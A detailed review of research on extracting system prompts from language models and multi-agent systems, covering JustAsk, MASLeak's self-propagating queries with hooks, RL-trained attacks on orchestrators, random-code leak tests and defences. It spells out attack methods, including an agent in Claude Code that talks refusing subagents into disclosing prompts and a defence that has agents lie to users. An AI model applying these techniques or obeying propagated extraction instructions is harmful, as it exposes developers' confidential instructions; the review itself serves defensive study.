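Flattery has failed once, but one failure is weak evidence, so the agent picks it again. If it fails a second time, its value drops to 1.55 and translation's rises to 1.60, so the agent tries translation next.

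JustAsk has no access to the real prompt, so it judges an extraction by how consistent the model's replies are, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The score is the average of self-consistency, which compares two replies obtained with the same skill, and cross-skill consistency, which compares replies obtained with different skills. The researchers count a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. They reason that a model would give different answers each time if it were inventing a prompt, but not if it were describing a real one.

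JustAsk was run on 41 models in January 2026 through OpenRouter, a gateway that offers hundreds of models from many companies. All 41 passed the threshold, 85% of them at the first attempt, so the selection rule had little effect. Models with private weights took an average of 4.8 messages, compared with 2.4 for models with downloadable weights and 1.3 for hobbyists' modified versions.

### What "100% success" measured

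*Just Ask* says in its lay summary that JustAsk recovered hidden instructions "nearly every time". The results for the 41 models don't support that, because many of these models may have had no hidden instructions. Someone who calls a model through a bare API usually supplies the whole input, including any system prompt. Some products on OpenRouter, such as Perplexity's search assistant, probably do add their own instructions.

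A model without a system prompt can still pass the test, because it learns during training how to describe itself. In the researchers' worked example, two replies both described a helpful, safe and honest assistant that declined illegal requests. The researchers counted this as a success, with a similarity of 0.891, but many models would answer that way with an empty system prompt.

Zheng and colleagues' breakdown of their extractions is consistent with this. Only one model's extraction (Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% of the total) was verbatim. Another 29% included detailed rules, and 68% contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

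Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) also named the wrong developer, and six of them never named the right one. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the skill. A company is unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own prompt. The researchers attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output, so at least part of these "extractions" came from training.

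The 100% success rate also depends on the threshold. It would have been 73% at a threshold of 0.80 and 46% at 0.85. The records are also not entirely clear. The full results list both kinds of consistency for all 41 models, but according to the caption, the researchers recorded self-consistency for two models and cross-skill consistency for 32.

### JustAsk against known prompts

JustAsk looks more capable in cases where its output could be compared with a real prompt. Its version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes. For one of the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the similarity was 0.94 to text that others had obtained by reverse-engineering the software. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and true similarity. That supports relying on the consistency score when a prompt exists, but not when a model might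 be describing itself from training.

In a further test, they gave four models the same 1,168-token prompt and allowed each attack three attempts. These are the best similarities to the true text:

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |
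| Inversion model | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.673 | 0.360 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that JustAsk's score fell only 3% between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, while Raccoon's fell 26%. But Raccoon's fixed catalogue scored higher on three of the four models, although the difference on Claude was negligible. An attacker with three attempts would have averaged 0.837 with the catalogue and 0.762 with JustAsk.

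JustAsk needs several attempts to benefit from what it learns. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked, without any of the skills, scored 0.801 after three attempts and did not improve with more. The full system scored 0.756 after three attempts, 0.867 after five and 0.889 after ten.

The researchers also attacked five products, with 15 attempts each. JustAsk averaged a similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.606 for Raccoon and 0.503 for PLeak. Two of the products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have their true prompts in public source code. JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI. The other three (Cursor's agent, Perplexity Sonar and GitHub's Copilot CLI) are closed, and the researchers do not say what text they compared the extracted prompts with. The two open-source results are therefore the strongest evidence, and they suggest that JustAsk recovers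 much of a real product's prompt but not reliably all of it.

### A random code in 363 models

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided mistaking plausible guesses for leaks by hiding a random 16-character code in the system prompt. A model couldn't produce the code by describing itself, and the researchers counted only an exact copy as a leak. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes guided by a human researcher, attacked all 363 models in a list they took from OpenRouter and froze on October 6, 2026.

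The agent got the code from 296 models. Another 17 were unavailable or couldn't take part in a text conversation, so the success rate among the models it could actually test was 86%. The remaining 50 included many of the newest models from the large laboratories:

| Developer | Disclosed the code | Did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
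| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked the code, although their predecessor GPT-5 did not. The last stage of the campaign concentrated on the models that had not leaked the code, and produced a single leak in about 2,700 conversations. This result is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from models available in January 2026, that current technology cannot keep prompts secret.

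Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that withstood their attacks might fail against others, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is far from the strongest attacker available. The test was also narrow. A code is easy to recognise as a secret and has to be reproduced character for character, while the refund rule could be revealed in any wording, perhaps in an answer that seems helpful. The result is therefore reassuring about planted strings, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 would keep a business rule secret.

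### Telling a model to keep its prompt secret

The simplest defence is a line in the prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts they had written themselves. In one version the prompt had no such line, in another it asked the model not to share its configuration, and in an "attack-aware" version it described the 28 skills and told the model how to respond to them. The similarity between the extracted and true prompts was:

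| Model | No instruction | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The short instruction reduced similarity by 6% on average and didn't help Claude at all. The attack-aware version reduced it by 18%, but it listed the exact techniques the attacker was using, and a real developer would not have that list.

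It is unclear how much leaked in any of these cases. The researchers built the prompts from the generic identities and principles they collected in their black-box runs, so an attacker could score fairly well by guessing that the model was meant to be helpful and avoid harm. The reported scores above 0.5 for every model, even with the attack-aware instruction, are therefore weak evidence of a leak. The researchers first planned to hide API keys in the prompts, but dropped this partly because the keys "proved impractical to extract".

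The random-code experiment is a harsher test of instructions. Serpa and colleagues' prompt told each model never to reveal the code and specifically ruled out translation. Even so, 116 models gave it up when the agent asked them to translate their instructions into French, and another 67 did so when it asked for a rewrite in simpler English. (The agent tried French first, so these numbers don't show that French works better.)

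Cao and colleagues found similar results with three small open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to rate how closely the extracted text matched the true prompt, from 1 to 10. Under one of the strongest attacks on Llama 3 8B, the average rating was 8.43 without a defence and 7.85 with a reminder to keep the prompt confidential.

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, that instructions are effective. The conclusions may differ because that study dealt with attempts to extract the exact prompt, and an instruction could well prevent verbatim leaks without preventing semantic ones. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* rated such instructions inadequate in 2023.

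*PSM* (2025) describes a way to improve the wording of a prompt's protective instructions automatically. A language model writes a short protective passage for the end of the system prompt and revises it repeatedly. The method doesn't need access to the target model's weights, so it suits companies that use a model through an API.

### Training, and what the laboratories ask of their models

An instruction in the prompt can only be as effective as the model's tendency to put system instructions first. Instruction-hierarchy training tries to strengthen that tendency. Wallace and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, observed that models often gave developer and user text the same priority. They defined an order in which system instructions outrank user messages, which outrank text from tools and documents. They then trained a model on examples where these sources conflict, teaching it to follow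 the higher-ranked one. In this training, the correct response to a user who asks for a confidential prompt is to decline.

Wallace and colleagues found that this made models more robust. But as Serpa and colleagues point out, the model learns the order from training and nothing in its design enforces it, so an attack unlike the training examples can still succeed. Better training may explain why the newest models kept the random code secret, but the experiment can't show the reason, and the laboratories might also be screening requests.

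Laboratories also publish rules for how their models should respond. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says they should treat the exact wording of system and developer messages as privileged unless the context suggests otherwise. A model should refuse when a user probes for privileged content, and should not reveal it in any form, including a paraphrase, that would let the user reconstruct it.

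Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to decline to share a system prompt but sets strict standards of honesty. Claude can tell a customer that it won't discuss its instructions, but it presumably shouldn't claim to have none. These rules describe the companies' aims, but models from both companies revealed the random code in Serpa and colleagues' tests.

Developers can screen incoming messages with separate software instead of relying on the model's judgement. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which checks each message for an obvious extraction attempt and looks for related queries that together amount to one. It doesn't need to see the system prompt or the model's replies. In tests where AdvGuard screened queries from PLeak and LeakAgent as those attacks adapted to the responses, at most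 1% of attempts extracted the exact prompt. Shorter passages leaked in 1% to 9% of attempts.

A multi-agent system could make such screening harder. If the dispatcher rewrites a customer's messages before passing them on, the policy agent cannot screen the original series of queries.

### Replacing the prompt with something unreadable

A developer can try to stop a model from repeating its system prompt by keeping the prompt's text out of the input. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) groups several defences that do this under the name "soft system prompts". They replace the readable prompt with numbers that have the same effect on the model's behaviour.

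ProxyPrompt does this at the point where text enters the model. A model converts each token into an embedding before it processes it, and a developer with access to the weights can supply embeddings that match no real words. Zhuang and colleagues search for a set of embeddings, the proxy, that minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = *L*(answers with the original prompt, answers with the proxy) + *L*(reply to a request for the prompt, decoy sentence)

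Each *L* is small when the two texts in its brackets are close. The first term keeps the proxy useful by requiring the model to answer ordinary questions as it did before. The second trains the model to produce a decoy, "Stop stealing the prompts!", when someone asks for its prompt. While searching for the proxy, the researchers also add an instruction that tells the model to repeat its prompt on request, which imitates a successful attack. They remove this instruction before the proxy goes into use.

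ProxyPrompt, a defence against prompt extraction, protected 250 of 264 combinations of system prompt and model (94.7%). The next-best defence, an output filter, protected 113. The tests covered 88 system prompts on each of three models, Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and used 193 attack queries from four earlier studies.

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* describes a similar method, but Zhuang and colleagues say it protects less because it optimises only for usefulness. A developer could also combine ProxyPrompt with ordinary text, using a proxy for the confidential rules and leaving the rest of the prompt readable.

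Cao and colleagues' SysVec makes the change deeper inside the model. At each layer a model represents its input as lists of numbers, called activations, and SysVec adds a fixed vector to them at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the vector that stands in for the system prompt and *α* sets the vector's strength. To find *v*, the researchers collected pairs of answers to 800 questions for each application, one written with the system prompt and one without. They then adjusted *v* until the model, with no prompt in its input, favoured the answers written with the prompt.

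SysVec lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 8.43 to 3.56. Across ten attacks and three models, its average scores were between 1.2 and 3.7. The scale starts at 1, so the judge still found some resemblance to the true prompts. This is not surprising, because a model that acts as a Stoic philosopher will reveal its role when asked about Stoicism. The models followed their instructions about as well with SysVec as with a written prompt.

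Both methods require access to the model's internals, so companies that use GPT or Claude through an API can't apply them. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer proxy optimisation as a service. The published tests used fairly small or old models. Developers would presumably also have to repeat the optimisation whenever the confidential instructions changed.

Even a perfect proxy would hide only the original prompt's wording. Customers could still find the refund threshold by trial and error. The policy agent might also keep telling the writer why it approved a claim, because a proxy that reproduces the original prompt's behaviour will probably reproduce its explanations too.

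## Getting a whole chain of agents to disclose their prompts

When several agents work in sequence, an attacker can usually write only to the first and read only the last one's output. Suppose the online shop rebuilds its refund service as a fixed chain of four agents. An intake agent turns the customer's message into a short claim, the policy agent decides whether to pay, a checking agent looks for mistakes, and the writer agent replies to the customer. The rule about claims under $80 is in the policy agent's system prompt, and customers never communicate directly with that agent.

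A request that would get the prompt out of the policy agent alone can now fail in two more ways. The intake agent may leave the request out of the claim because it has nothing to do with a refund. If the policy agent receives and answers it, the checking agent or the writer may drop the answer for the same reason. Li and colleagues call what a user sees of an agent's work a "lossy projection" of what the model wrote, and in a chain every step can lose text.

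*MASLeak*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues, presents an attack on whole chains of agents. They posted a first version in May 2025 as *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, which helps explain why they tested mostly models from 2024. The attacker knows what the application is for, such as financial advice, but not how many agents it has, what their prompts contain or which model they use.

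### The probability of getting a prompt out

Wang and colleagues represent an application as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. The first agent's output is

*r*₁ = *f*₁(*p*₁, *t*₁, Tool₁, *q*)

and the output of any later agent *i* is

*rᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*pᵢ*, *tᵢ*, Toolᵢ, *Iᵢ*)

Here *p* is an agent's system prompt, *t* its task instructions, Tool its set of tools, *q* the user's query and *I* the outputs of the agents directly before it. (Many applications put the task instructions in the system prompt, but some frameworks keep them separate.) Only the first formula contains *q*, and the attacker sees only the last agent's *r*. The attacker tries to use that *r* to recover every agent's system prompt, task instructions and tools, as well as the number of agents and the topology.

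Three things have to happen before an agent's prompt reaches the attacker, so the probability of success is a product:

P(success) = P(propagate) × P(leak) × P(retain)

P(propagate) is the probability that the attacker's instruction reaches the agent. P(leak) is the probability that the agent then discloses its prompt, and P(retain) is the probability that the disclosed prompt survives to the final output. Each is conditional on the steps before it. Attacks designed for a single agent raise only P(leak).

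Some invented numbers show how this works in the refund chain. Suppose each agent has a 95% chance of passing on the attacker's instruction and a 95% chance of passing on text that has already leaked, and that the policy agent discloses its prompt 90% of the time when asked. The instruction has to get through one agent and the leaked prompt through two, so the probability is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.77

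If the shop adds software that summarises messages between agents, and this cuts retention to 0.6 per agent, the probability falls to

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6² ≈ 0.31

In practice a summariser would probably remove some of the attacker's instructions too, which would lower the figure further. The same calculation for the other agents shows that the benefit depends on where a prompt sits in the chain:

| Agent | Without a summariser | With a summariser |
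|---|---|---|
| Intake | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Policy | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Checking | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Writer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The summariser does not protect the writer's prompt, because no other agent handles the writer's output. Based on these numbers, the shop should keep confidential rules out of the last agent's prompt.

The attacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, the probability of extracting the policy prompt at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.69³, or about 0.67. They probably aren't, since a summariser that removes the prompt once is likely to remove it again.

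### The three parts of the query

A MASLeak query has one part for each of the three probabilities. The leak part is a request for an agent's instructions, tools or name. MASLeak uses requests written by people or by a language model, because calculating the best wording takes a lot of computing power and requires access to the model's weights.

The retain part gives the agent a form to fill in. The form is laid out like program code because models tend to follow a fixed format more faithfully than loose text. It includes an example entry, which the researchers call a hook. The hook is an invented prompt or set of instructions for a plausible agent in the same line of business, and a language model writes it from public descriptions of similar applications. For the refund service, the hook might describe an agent that assesses warranty claims. The policy agent would then add its own instructions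 in the same style.

In the propagate part, the attacker instructs each agent to copy the entire query into its output, the way a computer worm copies itself between machines. The next agent therefore receives both the attacker's instructions and the form with everything collected so far.

Wang and colleagues compared versions of the attack using an overall score from 0 to 1, the average of seven measures: similarity and exact match for system prompts, the same two for task instructions, and accuracy for tools, the number of agents and the topology. Most of the comparisons used GPT-4o-mini on a subset of the test systems, where the standard attack scored 0.743.

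The hook was essential. Without one, every measure was below 0.35. One hook gave the best results, and adding more cluttered the messages. The wording of the leak part hardly mattered. Requests written by people scored 0.771, those written by a model 0.767, and the standard mixture 0.743.

The researchers also adapted four attacks designed for single models, adding components to carry each one through the chain. The adapted attacks scored between 0.010 and 0.091, below the 0.182 scored by a language model that guessed the configuration from a description of the application's task. The attacks probably lacked a convincing hook, since they had some means of spreading and the wording of the request matters so little.

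### Reconstruction from several replies

A reply may be incomplete, and an agent may invent a tool or an instruction. MASLeak therefore sends several queries with different hooks, finds the completed forms in the replies and compares them in pairs. It keeps the longest passage that two replies share.

The attacker counts the agents by their names. To work out the topology, the attacker first assumes that the agents are connected in a straight line, in the order they appear on the form, and then corrects this using what each agent reported about the agents before it. The attacker matches tool names to a list of publicly available tools, so the method can't reproduce a company's private tools.

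An extraction took 8.7 queries on average and nearly always less than 11 seconds. If those queries cover all five kinds of information, each kind gets fewer than two on average, so the check for agreement must often have very few answers to compare. The check also can't catch a mistake that an agent makes every time.

### Results on 810 synthetic systems

The main test used 810 applications that the researchers generated automatically for software development, finance and medicine. Each had between three and six agents, in one of five topologies. These are the average scores on four models:

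| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts: similarity | 0.853 | 0.775 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| System prompts: exact match | 0.724 | 0.597 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
| Task instructions: similarity | 0.890 | 0.727 | 0.846 | 0.760 |
| Task instructions: exact match | 0.802 | 0.598 | 0.665 | 0.644 |
| Tools | 0.567 | 0.711 | 0.442 | 0.352 |
| Number of agents | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.944 |
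| Topology | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Overall | 0.818 | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.696 |

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions. That matches the GPT-4o results, where the two similarity scores average 0.87, but the same average is between 0.74 and 0.78 on the other three models. The 87% figure measures similarity, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Exact-match rates, which are stricter, range from 52% to 72% for system prompts.

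Even so, this is stronger evidence of real leakage than most of JustAsk's results, which a model could have produced by describing itself. The model that guessed prompts from the task description never matched one exactly, and its guesses at system prompts had an average similarity of only 0.21.

The attack tended to recover either almost everything or nothing. Successful extractions of system prompts had an average similarity of 0.991 on GPT-4o and 0.989 on GPT-4o-mini. If failed attempts scored close to zero, the attack worked about 86% of the time on GPT-4o and 74% on GPT-4o-mini. When Wang and colleagues examined a sample of the worst failures, they found that GPT-4o had mostly refused to disclose the text or pass it on, while weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini, had lost the text before it reached the final output.

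They suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable, presumably because they follow instructions better. Their results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit that pattern, as does another test in which the small Mistral-7B scored 0.611 and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.788. But Serpa and colleagues found that several of the newest models kept a random code secret when older ones did not, so the trend may not have continued.

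### Effects of topology, size and settings

Averaging the overall scores across the three fields gives these results for each topology:

| Topology | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Complete | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Tree | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

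Chains leaked most on the two GPT models and complete groups leaked most on Llama and Qwen, although Wang and colleagues write that chains leak most on every model. Trees and random graphs leaked least on all four models. This may be because agents on separate branches fill in separate copies of the form, which a later agent has to combine without losing anything.

The results for chains look quite different from those in MAMA, where chains leaked least on Llama and DeepSeek. The agents in MAMA had no instruction to copy secrets, so a secret travelled only as far as agents happened to repeat it. A MASLeak query instructs every agent to copy everything, so a long path is much less of an obstacle. The published version of MAMA advises developers to prefer sparse or hierarchical links and to keep likely attackers far from sensitive agents. The evidence from both experiments supports using a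 tree, but only MAMA's supports using a chain.

Leakage scores fell gradually as the number of agents rose from three to six, although most stayed above 0.6. The probability formula predicts such a decline. With the numbers from the refund example, it gives 0.81 for a chain of three agents and 0.70 for six.

Changing how the agents worked made little difference. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's word choices more random, reduced the overall score from 0.743 to 0.651. Asking agents to reason step by step raised it slightly, to 0.778, perhaps because reasoning gives prompt text another place to appear. Adding refusal instructions lowered it only to 0.704.

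### Tests on CrewAI and Coze

In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues attacked ten applications built with CrewAI and ten on Coze, a platform that hosts agents and hides their configuration from users. The attack scored 79.2% overall on CrewAI and 81.4% on Coze. The extracted system prompts matched the originals exactly in 63% of cases on CrewAI and 62% on Coze.

The CrewAI applications were official examples with public prompts. For Coze, the researchers recruited experts with doctoral-level training, who weren't told how the attack worked, to build ten new applications modelled on the platform's most popular ones. The researchers didn't want to attack other people's products, and they would have had no true prompts to compare the results with. The results therefore apply to real platforms and realistic designs, but the researchers didn't test the attack on any company's product.

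Scores varied a lot within each group. On CrewAI, they ranged from 22.7% for a screenplay writer to 95.9% for a program that builds web pages. On Coze, the attack recovered everything from a financial planner but scored 47.2% on a tool that records medical symptoms.

Small omissions can matter more than these scores suggest. In one CrewAI application for stock analysis, the recovered prompt lacked only the last sentence, which told the agent to impress customers with its data. A competitor copying the application would hardly notice the omission, but a fraudulent customer who recovered all of the refund service's policy prompt except the sentence about $80 would have gained very little.

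### Rebuilt copies

Wang and colleagues then built copies from the stolen configurations and ran them on the same tasks as the originals. They measured how similar the outputs were and had GPT-5 rate the quality of each system's answers from 0 to 5.

| Model | Similarity of outputs | Rating of original | Rating of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.954 | 3.94 | 3.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.949 | 3.02 | 3.11 |
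| GPT-4o-mini | 0.937 | 2.45 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.893 | 2.02 | 2.10 |

The average similarity was 93%, and three of the four copies scored slightly higher than the original.

It isn't clear how much the stolen prompts contributed, though, because two systems that run the same model on the same task will often give similar answers whatever their prompts contain. The paper reports no comparison with a copy built from guessed prompts or with the model working alone, either of which would have helped to show the stolen prompts' effect.

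### Defences against MASLeak

Some frameworks process messages between agents, usually to keep them short or relevant. Wang and colleagues tested a summariser that compressed long messages and a filter that removed responses with unexpected content.

| Measure | No processing | Summariser | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts: similarity | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.678 |
| System prompts: exact match | 0.623 | 0.551 | 0.566 |
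| Task instructions: similarity | 0.821 | 0.492 | 0.517 |
| Task instructions: exact match | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.467 |

Both protected task instructions much better than system prompts. The summariser reduced similarity by 40% for task instructions but by only 12% for system prompts, a far smaller effect than in the invented refund example. A stricter filter would probably do better. Under the result-only design, the policy agent could give only three fixed answers, so it couldn't pass on its prompt or the attacker's query.

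The researchers also tried three ways of making agents ignore the attack. The first adds a warning to the agent's instructions that users may try to change them. The second, which they call sandwich prevention, repeats the agent's task after the incoming text. The third puts delimiters around the incoming text to get the model to treat it as data. They applied each defence to every agent, and then to the first agent alone.

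| Defence | Overall score, every agent protected | Overall score, first agent protected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Warning | 0.454 | 0.640 |
| Sandwich prevention | 0.481 | 0.651 |
| Delimiters | 0.498 | 0.682 |

With every agent protected, the exact-match rate for system prompts fell from 62% to between 28% and 31%. The attack needs every agent along the path to comply, so a single agent that ignores it can break the chain, and protecting more agents makes this more likely. More than a quarter of the system prompts still leaked word for word, which many developers would find unacceptable.

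Two other defences try to detect the attack. Known-answer detection adds an instruction to an agent's message, telling a model to repeat a set phrase and ignore the rest of the message. If the phrase doesn't appear in the output, the message probably contains other instructions that the model followed instead. This method caught 26.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless messages. On a busy service, these false alarms could easily outnumber the real attacks. When the researchers checked only the first agent, the method caught 18.2% of attacks.

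Perplexity detection flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the assumption that an injected instruction will be out of place. Its AUC was 0.71, so a randomly chosen attack message had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC was similar, at 0.73, when the researchers checked only the first agent. MASLeak is probably hard to detect this way because its hooks imitate text that belongs in the application.

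Protecting every agent made responses take 2.1 times as long. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research on prompt injection that found a drop of more than 20% in task performance, but they did not measure this on their own systems.

AdvGuard might do better because it looks for related queries, and MASLeak sends several. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that AdvGuard detected every attack in multi-turn tests, with an F1 score (which also penalizes false alarms) between 97% and 99%. It is unclear whether MASLeak's queries would look related in the same way as those in the tests.

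Some evidence suggests that newer models and guards leak less. *MAS-Guard* (2026) presents a guard for multi-agent systems and tests it with GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks from AgentLeak from 23.1% to 5.0%. But AgentLeak measures leaks of users' data, so these figures don't show how well the same system would protect its prompts.

### Systems with a coordinator

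Wang and colleagues studied only fixed topologies, excluding systems in which an orchestrator chooses the next agent at runtime. They defend the limit of six agents by noting that more than 85% of the applications they examined in four frameworks had between three and six.

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple orchestrator that chooses one of three subagents for each request and may rewrite the request before forwarding it. The attacker knows only the name or purpose of the subagent whose prompt they want.

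The ReMAS attack uses two language models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. One rewrites a known extraction request, and its reward depends on how closely the subagent's reply matches the true prompt in wording and length. The other writes text to surround the request, and earns a reward when the coordinator chooses the right subagent and forwards the request nearly unchanged. If the coordinator chooses the wrong subagent, the reward is zero. During training, the researchers could see which subagent the coordinator chose and what it forwarded, but in the tests they saw only the final answers.

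With Qwen3-8B running the agents, ReMAS reached the right subagent at least 98% of the time. It extracted the prompt in 62% to 89% of attempts, depending on the type of subagent, even though every subagent had explicit instructions to refuse. A judge model decided which attempts succeeded. Two general attack methods, PAIR and TAP, reached the right subagent only 12% to 36% of the time, about as often as a random choice among three would, and extracted the prompt in at most 11% of attempts. ReMAS was less effective on four other small models, with average success rates of 48% to 64%.

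ReMAS doesn't have to solve the retention problem because the chosen subagent's answer goes directly to the user. If a writer agent composed the final reply, as in the refund service, the leaked prompt would have to survive another step. The tests used 100 cases but only two system prompts for each type of subagent, and they included no large commercial models.

*Agent Harness Distillation* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacked Claude Code, Hermes and Oh-My-Pi, which plan a new workflow for every task. The systems ran on GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The aim was to learn how each system organised its work, including its subagents, tools and coordination methods, rather than recover its prompts word for word. The attacker casts doubt on the information in a task so that the system uses more tools and subagents to check it, then asks the system to describe what it did.

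On average, 83% of the recovered details matched what the system did during the attack, but only 48% matched what it did on the same task without an attack. The 48% figure is more useful for judging how much of the normal workflow an attacker could learn.

Cui and colleagues also gave a recovered workflow to other models and compared the results with the same models working alone, a comparison missing from *MASLeak*. Across three models and three benchmarks, the workflow improved accuracy by 6.7% on average, but not at all on the easiest benchmark. A stolen workflow can therefore be useful, but most of the performance comes from the model.

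Their defence is a standing instruction to answer such questions with a plausible but false account. In the main test, it reduced the 83% figure to 48% without harming performance on ordinary tasks. In a broader test with five models, the average fell only from 69% to 61%. The instruction also requires the agent to lie to users, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's honesty standards for Claude.

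### Hiding the topology

Some attackers map the agents to plan a further attack. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes an attacker who first asks the application about its agents, their roles and their instructions. A language model combines the answers and fills gaps with likely guesses, and the attacker uses the result to decide where to direct malicious instructions. The attack in *WebWeaver* (2026) takes over one agent and infers the rest of the topology from the messages visible to that agent, without needing other agents to give their names.

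Researchers have proposed two ways to mislead such attackers. The system in He, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, uses its real topology but rewrites what outsiders see to suggest a false one. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Illusion* that this fails if the original messages leak some other way. They instead add fake messages between agents that have no real link, choosing messages that barely affect the system's answers.

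With agents running on two small open-weight models, Illusion reduced the strongest attack's F1 score for identifying links from over 0.87 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of real links the attacker finds with the share of its guesses that are correct. When GPT-5.4 tried to infer the links, Illusion reduced the score from over 0.62 to below 0.38.

Neither method would keep the refund rule secret. Illusion assumes that the attacker already has the agents' messages to one another, including any in which the policy agent mentioned the $80 limit.

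## Agents and tools that extract another agent's prompt

A customer of the refund service can reach the policy agent only through other agents. Another agent or a tool may exchange messages with the policy agent directly, and an attacker who controls or misleads that agent or tool can use it to extract the policy agent's prompt. The attacker in MAMA was in this position, but it sought personal details rather than instructions.

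### Claude Code and its subagents

Zheng and colleagues began their work on JustAsk with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5. In Claude Code, a main agent talks to the user and gives work to four subagents. The researchers told the main agent that they wanted to compare its system prompt with those of its subagents, and it disclosed its own immediately. The subagents refused when the main agent passed on the request. The researchers then told the main agent to use extraction techniques, and it persuaded the subagents to comply.

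| Agent | Length of recovered prompt |
|---|---|
| General tasks | 2,181 tokens |
| Shell commands | 2,008 tokens |
| Main agent | 1,707 tokens |
| Planning | 638 tokens |
| Exploring files | 439 tokens |
| Total | 6,973 tokens |

The paper's introduction gives 6,973 tokens as the length of the main agent's prompt, but the detailed results show that this is the total for all five prompts. According to the same results, all five extractions used a single-message technique, which is hard to reconcile with the account of subagents that refused at first.

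The 0.94 similarity score compares the file-exploring subagent's extracted prompt with text recovered from the shipped software. This prompt makes up only 6% of the total. Both the extracted and the recovered versions forbid the subagent to create, change or delete files. The planning subagent's prompt also matched in its main rules. For the other three, the evidence is that repeated extractions agreed with each other. Such agreement is more convincing here than it was for models called through a bare API, because these agents certainly have prompts.

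It is doubtful whether this was a breach. Anthropic includes the prompts in software that users install, and Zheng and colleagues say that nobody explicitly enforces confidentiality in this case. The person asking was also a legitimate user of the tool. At most, knowing the rules for shell commands might make it easier to write a prompt injection that gets around them.

The subagents' behaviour matters more for other systems. They tended somewhat to protect their prompts, but stopped protecting them when the agent that assigns their work kept asking. If a customer could persuade the refund service's dispatcher to do the same, it would question the policy agent on the customer's behalf.

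### Why agents trust other agents

Agents have to rely on one another. A subagent that questioned every task would be useless, and it usually can't check why the orchestrator assigned one. Zheng and colleagues point out that subagents accept the orchestrator's account of the situation and that the orchestrator accepts what they send back.

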